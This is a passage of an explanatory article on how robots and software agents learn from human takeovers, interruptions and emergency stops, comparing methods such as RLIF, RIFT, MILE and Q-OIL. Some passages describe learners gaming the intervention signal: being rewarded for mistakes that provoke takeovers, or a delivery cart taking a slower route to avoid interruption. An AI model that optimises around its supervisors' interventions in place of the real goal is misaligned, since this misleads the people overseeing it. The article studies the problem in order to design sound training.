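Parents may decide in a similar way. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) finds that a parent's belief about a child's chance of success helps determine whether the parent takes over. A parent presumably forms that belief by watching several attempts.

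The participants' corrections were often poor. After an average correction, the robot would have needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal. People also tended to use a different solution from the one the robot ended up with, such as grasping an object from the other side. The measurements may exaggerate these faults because they rely on a value function, which can underrate ways of doing a task that differ from the one it learned from.

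### A takeover model with a memory

Teegavarapu and colleagues turn their finding into a takeover model. V is the value of a state for a robot that acts as well as possible from there on:

takeover probability = p₁ if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < g

takeover probability = p₂ otherwise

Here g is the least progress the supervisor accepts, and p₁ is larger than p₂. This is still a kind of threshold model, but it adds up losses over several steps. Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing, and γ = 0.99. Each wasted step then lowers the value by about 1%. The simulated supervisors of Luo and colleagues, who stepped in when an action was worth less than about 97% of their own, would let every wasted step pass, no matter how many there were. A supervisor who looks back over nine steps would notice that the robot had made no progress. The accumulated-error rule in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed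 Interventions* works similarly.

The best fit to the human data was k = 9 and g = −0.158. Because g is negative, standing still is not enough to count as a stall. If the robot's situation is worth 0.80, about 22 steps from the goal, its value has to fall below 0.64, about 44 steps from the goal, within nine steps to count as one. Dropping an object could cause such a fall. The fitted model therefore describes a supervisor who reacts more to setbacks than to slow progress.

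The researchers tested three models on takeovers that they had held back from the fitting:

| Model of the timing | Share of flagged moments with a takeover | Share of takeovers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress is the best of the three predictors, but more than four in five of its alarms are false and it misses two in five takeovers. Most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained.

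In a second test, the researchers checked whether the progress model leads to the right conclusions about training methods. Four people supervised six methods on two of the tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking, while those that followed the other two models matched it less closely. A random ordering of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But two of the six were versions of the researchers' own method, and two others, including RLIF, failed to learn in the time available, so the order of those two may be luck.

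The study's setting may also favour progress as an explanation. A simulated arm cannot hurt anyone, so participants had little reason to intervene for safety. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe them as intervening when the robot was unsuccessful or made insufficient progress. If the participants' briefing used similar words, it would have encouraged the pattern the researchers found. Eight experienced operators are also too few to show how safety drivers or warehouse workers decide when to intervene.

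### What each learner makes of a stall

Suppose the delivery cart is 10 m from its destination and keeps moving back and forth. Its supervisor takes over when the last four moves have brought it less than 1 m closer.

| Move | Direction | Distance left | Gain over four moves | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back | 11 m | – | No |
| 2 | Forward | 10 m | – | No |
| 3 | Back | 11 m | – | No |
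| 4 | Forward | 10 m | 0 m | Yes |

The takeover follows a forward move, which was the best move available. If the cart does the same in every run, the takeover rate is 0.5 for moving forward from 11 m and 0 for moving back from 10 m. The threshold and noisy-rational learners both attribute the takeovers to the current action, although the problem began earlier. The threshold learner will conclude that moving back is acceptable and moving forward is doubtful. With c = 2 and σ = 2, the noisy-rational formula converts the rate of 0.5 into a value gap of 2 for moving forward, when the true gap is zero.

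A learner that infers safety constraints would find that the takeovers all happen at the 10 m mark. It may forbid this harmless stretch of floor, although the cart has to cross it to make the delivery. Once the cart improves, it will get stuck somewhere else, and the apparent danger will move there.

The bare takeover penalty works better in this case because it also lowers the scores of earlier moves that can lead to a takeover. If the cart tries moving forward from 10 m and nobody interrupts, that move scores 0. Moving back scores about −0.5, because it leads to a spot where half the forward moves provoke a takeover. The cart will therefore learn to go forward from 10 m instead of backing up.

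The cart will also learn to avoid useful pauses. Suppose it can wait six moves for a lift and arrive after eight, or take a ramp and arrive after 20. The supervisor judges progress by visible movement and loses patience after four moves without any. The lift always leads to a takeover and the ramp never does, so a cart trained on the penalty will always take the ramp, even though the supervisor would prefer the faster delivery. A supervisor who judged progress by V would not cause this problem, because each move spent waiting brings the delivery one move closer.

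Giving the learner a memory of recent moves would remove part of the confusion. After move 3, the supervisor will take over whether the cart goes forward or back, so a learner that remembers the dithering can work out that the mistake came earlier. Memory does not help with the lift, because the supervisor objects to the wait itself.

### Takeovers that come too late

People sometimes react late because they are distracted or hope the robot will recover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measured how this delay affects HG-DAgger, a method that copies corrections, on a simulated walking humanoid. With equal amounts of data, the agent scored 4,165 when the simulated supervisor reacted quickly and 3,343 when it reacted slowly.

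In the method proposed there, the supervisor rates how late each takeover came. The scale runs from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has already happened or can no longer be prevented by the supervisor. These ratings allow comparisons between stretches of driving. If one stretch provoked a takeover only at tolerance 3, its accumulated error must exceed 3. If a supervisor with tolerance 2 did not take over during another stretch, that stretch's error was at most 2, so the first stretch was worse.

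Human supervisors tested this method in a highway simulation. The trained car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning, which treats the last steps before a takeover as bad and other steps as good. Part of the advantage came from extra runs without a supervisor, which the method automatically labelled 4 if they ended in a crash. Without these runs, the failure rate was 50%. The improvement was much smaller at a roundabout and an intersection. Still, asking the supervisor a quick question seems to give the learner information that it could not reliably get from the timing of takeovers alone.

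Pronovost and colleagues tested what happens when nobody tells the learner about the delay. In Lunar Lander, their simulated supervisor pressed the emergency stop a fixed number of steps after its rule called for a stop:

| Delay in steps | RLIF's success rate | RIFT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results at the shorter delays vary too much between training runs to show a steady decline, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. Discounting cannot explain the collapse, because with γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 32 steps after a mistake still counts for 72% of its full size.

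By the time the delayed stop arrives, the lander's state may no longer show the mistake. If the lander descends too fast and then recovers, the penalty falls on good flying. If a flight ended before the delay was over, the experiment moved the stop to the last step. A gentle touchdown could therefore receive the penalty for an earlier error, which may have taught RLIF not to land at all.

RIFT receives the same misplaced penalties, but it compensates by staying close to a good prior policy, not by inferring what the late supervisor objected to.

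### Why false alarms do more harm than missed takeovers

The same researchers added two kinds of random error. In one set of runs, the supervisor missed a fixed share of the steps that called for a stop. RIFT still landed successfully 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of those steps, while RLIF's success rate fell from 66% to 20%.

Missed takeovers shrink the average penalty without changing which actions receive it. If the supervisor misses 99% of offending actions, their average penalty falls from 1 to 0.01. That is still ten times the weight (ω = 0.001) that Pronovost and colleagues put on the prior policy in Lunar Lander. When the average penalty was ten times the weight, the delivery cart practically stopped scraping shelves. The learner needs more data when takeovers are this rare, but it can still learn which actions to avoid.

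In the other set of runs, the supervisor sometimes stopped a lander that was flying correctly. When false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt 95% of successful flights, RIFT's success rate was 85%. At 99%, it fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%, so the prior policy no longer gave an advantage.

Random false alarms cause problems mainly by ending flights early. The penalty itself matters less, because it falls on good and bad actions alike. If a successful flight takes 200 steps, a false-alarm rate of 99% per flight corresponds to only 2.3% per step. At that rate, one flight in ten gets halfway and one in a hundred reaches the ground. The agent therefore gets plenty of practice at the start of the flight and almost none at landing.

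A supervisor who takes the controls and then hands them back would harm the agent's learning less, since the agent would still see the rest of the flight. With emergency stops, though, a supervisor who follows the usual advice to stop the robot when in doubt prevents accidents but also keeps the agent from seeing the later parts of the task.

### Using corrections to guide exploration

Q-OIL, the training method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their findings, defines the goal with a separate reward for finishing the task. It uses the supervisor's corrections only as suggestions of actions worth trying, and does not infer the supervisor's values from takeovers.

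The method adds a small bonus b to every step under human control and learns two value functions, each from its own target:

task value: task reward + γ × task value of the next step

optimistic value: task reward + b + γ × task value of the next step

On steps without a takeover, b is zero. The policy favours actions with a high optimistic value, so it tries the human's moves more often. It also imitates the corrections directly, but with a low weight.

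Using a single value function would reward the robot for mistakes that provoke takeovers. Suppose the bonus is b = 0.1, the discount factor is γ = 0.99 and the supervisor keeps control for ten steps. The bonuses add up to 0.96, so the mistake that provoked the takeover would gain 0.95 in value, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for finishing the task. Q-OIL prevents this because both targets use the task value of the next step, which contains no bonuses. Each correction therefore gains 0.1, and the mistake before it gains nothing. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single value function failed when the bonus was large.

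The bonus fades as the robot adopts the human's moves, because the robot earns no bonus for making them itself. If a human made 10 of the 100 recorded uses of a move, the average bonus for that move is 0.01. A clumsy correction can therefore mislead the robot for a while, but the task reward should eventually outweigh the bonus. The imitation term has a fixed weight, so it does not fade in the same way.

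On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. The same training without the bonus never succeeded. When the task was pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and training without the bonus in 3 of 10, but with so few trials the difference could be chance. The human was also in control for less of the training time with Q-OIL, 18% instead of 25% for the backpack and 11% instead of 24% for the beans.

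Q-OIL relies less on an accurate model of the supervisor than RLIF or MILE does, because someone has already supplied a reward that identifies success. These results therefore do not show that it models supervisors better. Where nobody can write such a reward, the learner still needs an assumption about what the takeovers mean.

### Interruptions of software agents

A supervisor's behaviour can also change over months. As users of Anthropic's coding agent gained experience, they interrupted more often and let the agent act without any approval in over 40% of sessions, up from about 20%. An experienced user who interrupts may be looking at the work for the first time in several minutes, so the interruption could concern any action the agent has taken since the user last looked.

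Anthropic suggests that closer monitoring and harder tasks may also contribute to the higher interruption rate. But among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Interruptions also capture only a small part of what users object to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 46%, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The 46% may be imprecise because a language model classified these messages, and the share may differ among other users because these developers were early adopters.

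Almost half of the turns that users allowed to finish led to a complaint. One likely reason is that half of all turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, which leaves users little time to step in. A learner that treated every uninterrupted turn as acceptable would be wrong about nearly half of them. The missing objections are in the user's next message, so a learner that reads the conversation can recover many of them, whereas a robot's log usually has no equivalent.

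Developers' accounts suggest that they step in mainly because an agent is not doing what they asked, rather than because it is doing something dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about their reasons for intervening. 65% selected that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% that it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% a risky or destructive command. A safety constraint learned from all their interruptions would contain many rules that apply only to a single task.

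In the survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%. Pooling many users' logs could therefore distort what a learner infers, as it did for the two corridors.

Approval also doesn't show that a user has judged an action safe. In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that the lack of an objection can be weak evidence of safety even where mistakes could injure someone.

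## Can the data show which supervisor model is right?

So far, the learner has had to assume a takeover model. Inferring one from the log would be better, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour alone is never enough to separate a person's values from the way they act on them.

We can describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes every bias, habit and mistake, so a takeover model is a planner for supervisors. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. More observations would not help, because this holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

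Suppose the delivery cart's supervisor always takes over when the cart waits or scrapes a shelf, and never when it passes wide or close. All of these explanations fit:

| What the supervisor values | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| Passing wide most, scraping least | They take over when the loss is large |
| Scraping most, passing wide least | They do the opposite of what their values recommend |
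| Nothing | They take over by reflex when the cart waits or scrapes |
| Making exactly the choices they make | They always make the choice they value most at that moment |

The last three explanations are implausible, but more plausible ones can be just as hard to tell apart. A strict supervisor might take over when the loss exceeds 1, and put the loss at 2 for waiting and 5 for scraping. A lax one might take over when the loss exceeds 2, and put the loss at 4 for waiting and 10 for scraping. Their logs would be identical. But if the cart could take a detour with a loss of 3, the strict supervisor would prefer that it wait, and the lax one would prefer the detour.

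### Why a preference for simplicity fails

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The reflex explanation is about that short, since it consists of the behaviour plus the statement that the supervisor values nothing. The reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the true one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a supervisor's values from their opposite.

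The true explanation is probably longer. It would have to specify how much tiredness, impatience and misjudged distances each contribute to takeovers, and the behaviour doesn't determine those amounts. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by examples of human bias. The rest of the argument requires a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character.

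### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own result by saying that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which values are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. MILE is built on one such assumption, that supervisors choose better actions more often, which excludes the reversed supervisor. This assumption is sensible, but we cannot confirm it from the log.

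Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident play that his hand is better. Inspecting her reasoning would show whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner. Similarly, a researcher could record whether a supervisor looked at the shelf or the clock before taking over, but would still have to assume what a glance at the clock means.

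A researcher can also do more than watch. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the results. If the user overlooks a quarter of the successes of an option that works 80% of the time, they behave exactly like an accurate user whose option works 60% of the time, so watching their choices will never reveal the bias.

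Confirmation bias is easier to detect. If the researcher makes a trusted option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it, while a user who discounts unwelcome evidence keeps choosing it. This test does not detect a user who overlooks successes, because it produces none. The equivalent test for supervisors would be to stage robot failures and see who loses confidence in the robot.

Some purposes do not require the true values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions for new conditions, but it also cites work showing that some of those predictions are correct even when the rewards are wrong. An agent that only has to avoid takeovers by the same supervisor on the same task needs just the takeover rates.

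### How well MILE predicts takeovers

MILE's policy depends on its takeover model, so Korkmaz and Bıyık tested that model on 10 participants, who supervised the robot arm as it tried to fit the block into the box. In one experiment, each participant supervised five runs, and MILE then retrained the policy once. In the other, each participant supervised five rounds of two runs, and MILE retrained the policy after each round. The participants received no instructions on how often to step in, and their takeover rate was about 30% to 40%.

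MILE predicted takeovers better than two alternatives. One always predicted no takeover, which would be right 60% to 70% of the time at those takeover rates. The other was a neural network that learned to classify takeovers from earlier rounds, without a model of why they happen. Korkmaz and Bıyık chart the scores but give no exact figures.

The neural network had few runs to learn from, so the result may mainly show that a model with built-in structure works better with little data. The comparison also left out other supervisor models, such as a threshold model or one based on recent progress. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate, which is some evidence that the policy moved in a direction they liked, but it does not show that MILE had learned how much they disliked each mistake.

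### Why good predictions do not validate the values

The noisy-rational supervisor with c = 2 and σ = 2 took over at rates of 0.16, 0.31, 0.84 and 1.00 for the cart's four moves. A list of these rates is a pure model of tolerance, and it predicts takeovers as well as possible without specifying what the supervisor values. The noisy-rational model makes the same predictions whether it uses the supervisor's correct values or halves those values along with c and σ.

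Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is a particularly weak test. The best guess is a takeover when the cart waits or scrapes and no takeover when it passes. If the four moves are equally common, these guesses are right 84% of the time. A threshold model with δ = 2 makes the same guesses, so it scores the same, even though it wrongly treats waiting and scraping as equally likely to provoke a takeover.

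Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the guesses would separate these two models. After 100 meetings, the log would typically be about 400 times as probable under the noisy-rational model as under the best-fitting threshold model. Data can therefore show which rule fits better, as in Teegavarapu and colleagues' comparison of timing rules, but the better-fitting rule may still contain the wrong values.

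A predictor can even be useful without representing values. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 20 people each completed 10 shared tasks and 10 of their own with a web agent. The researchers trained language models to predict whether the user would step in, based on the web page, the agent's proposed action and the history. Training improved prediction accuracy by 61% to 63%, and users rated an agent with these predictions about 37% more useful. Some users rarely stepped in, while others took over late and finished the task themselves. A predictor can learn these styles without learning what anyone wanted from the task.

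### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A researcher can test explanations that fit the same log by changing something that should affect the supervisor's behaviour but not their values, or the other way round. This test still requires an assumption, for instance that moving the joystick out of reach does not change how much the supervisor minds a scraped shelf.

| Experiment | Prediction if takeovers reflect a task reward | Prediction if they reflect a safety constraint | Prediction if they reflect only tolerance |
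|---|---|---|---|
| Make taking over harder | Takeovers for small losses disappear first | Takeovers for scraping continue | No fixed set of values fits both logs |
| Give the supervisor a second task | Takeovers become rarer, but the moves keep their order | The supervisor misses only scrapes they did not see | The supervisor also lets pass scrapes they saw |
| Send the cart back empty | Takeovers for waiting stop | Takeovers for scraping continue, and waiting never provoked any | Takeovers for waiting may continue out of habit |
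| Ask the same person for ratings | Ratings and takeover rates give the same order | Only scraping is unacceptable | The person gives low ratings to moves they let pass |

The change in effort has to be large to tell the models apart. In the two-corridor example, even the busy supervisor (c = 6) took over for 98% of scrapes, so a strong preference still looks like a constraint. At c = 10, a noisily rational supervisor would let half the scrapes pass, and at c = 14 almost all of them, while a supervisor who considers scraping forbidden would keep stepping in. An experiment like this should use a simulator.

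An inattentive supervisor who watches the cart half the time would intervene half as often for every move, so the takeover rate for scraping would drop to 0.50. Extra effort, unless extreme, would barely change that rate because scraping is such a large loss. An eye tracker could show which scrapes the supervisor saw.

By sending the cart back empty, a researcher can show that the objection to waiting depends on the task. Showing that the objection to scraping is absolute also requires a task in which scraping would save a lot, such as the defibrillator delivery.

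Ratings and demonstrations are also behaviour and contain errors, but they are useful because their errors have different causes. An awkward joystick or a lack of skill can affect a demonstration, but an awkward joystick can't affect a questionnaire. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

Chan and colleagues point out that with real people, there is also no true reward to check the result against. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a practical substitute. The researchers used two kinds of questions to learn two reward functions for each of 10 participants, then asked the participants which of the resulting behaviours they preferred in 10 test environments. A similar study could compare a reward learned from takeovers with one learned from ratings.

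### What supervisors did when conditions changed

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, tested divided attention. Eleven students had to keep a cursor on a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected groceries. Their interruption rate was 9.5%, compared with 17.3% in the researchers' earlier study without the ball. The studies were separate, so other differences between them may have contributed.

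A successful collection earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an interruption earned nothing, so someone who cared only about these points should interrupt when the chance of failure exceeds 3/7, or 43%. An interruption could also lose them half a point on the ball task, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Part of the drop in interruptions may therefore have been a sensible response to the scoring.

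The researchers also fitted a takeover model that uses the difficulty of the collection, the person's trust in the robot and their engagement with the ball task. For a difficult collection and a trust level of 7 out of 10, the model predicts a 9% chance of interruption when engagement is 9 out of 10 and 33% when it is 5. The robot's skill and the score for a collection are the same in both cases. A learner that left out engagement could mistake the difference for a change in what the person wanted.

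Supervisors also adjust their standards to the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Half supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials without corrections, and half supervised an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. Participants failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's mistakes and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. They needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's successes and 2.0% of the incompetent robot's.

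One fixed threshold cannot explain this, since the task was the same for everyone. MILE's model would predict the opposite pattern, other things being equal, because a supervisor who expects failure should be more willing to step in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue could also explain the pattern, because the incompetent robot needed correcting in 48 of its 64 trials.

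People can also react differently to the same robot behaviour. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone had the same goal, to explore as much as possible, but novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and expert users. The researchers' explanation is that the more experienced users knew the robot well enough to give it time to free itself. A learner might wrongly conclude that novices had higher standards. The study included only five experts, and its analysis treats each person's four recordings as independent, which may overstate the statistical significance.

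No experiment seems to have varied how hard it is for real supervisors to take over. Wang and colleagues only measured how hard people pushed the arm, and found that greater effort went with slightly more precise corrections. In the simulations of *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), raising the penalty for human control from 0.75 to 1.25 reduced the time under human control and increased incidents. But these simulations concern the best time to hand over control, so they are not evidence of how people respond to effort.

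### Estimating the supervisor and the reward together

A researcher can use a task with a known reward to measure the supervisor's noise and effort. Suppose the cart's supervisor first plays a game in which the cart loses 4 points for waiting and none for passing wide. The supervisor takes over in 84% of meetings when the cart waits and 16% when it passes wide. These rates correspond to 1 and −1 on the normal curve, so σ = 4/2 = 2 and c = 2. The learner can then convert takeover rates in the real corridor into value gaps, assuming that noise and effort are the same in both places and that a point in the game matters as much to the supervisor as a unit of real value.

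In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of calibration on simulated people in small grid worlds. Separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, they estimated the reliability β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people were very noisy, the estimated β gave much better results than a default of 1 and nearly matched the true value. The study with real people covered demonstrations and comparisons but not stops.

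Overestimating reliability did the most harm. Suppose the supervisor once makes a choice worth 4 less than the best one. With β = 0.5, the probability of this slip under the true values is at most e⁻², or 0.14. With β = 2, it is at most e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, so a single slip almost rules out the true values. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate of β when in doubt. Their learner tracks a range of possible rewards, and the advice may not suit MILE, which becomes more decisive if it overestimates the supervisor's noise.

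Partial knowledge of the reward can also be enough for calibration. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated people's driving expertise from only the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. A known safety constraint could serve the same purpose for takeovers if the supervisor sometimes fails to enforce it.

Without a known reward, the learner has to estimate everything at once. MILE fits the policy and the supervisor's mental model together, but the researcher still sets c and σ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the rewards and rationality of players in competitive games. It proves that, once the overall size of the reward is fixed, the answer is unique only if the players do not choose completely at random and the reward's features have distinguishable effects on their behaviour.

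If the assumed size is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of the features. The cart's learner could work out only that waiting is four times as bad as passing close, so it would likewise need just one known cost to calculate the other. If the operator knows that waiting costs £8, the learner can infer that passing close costs about £2.
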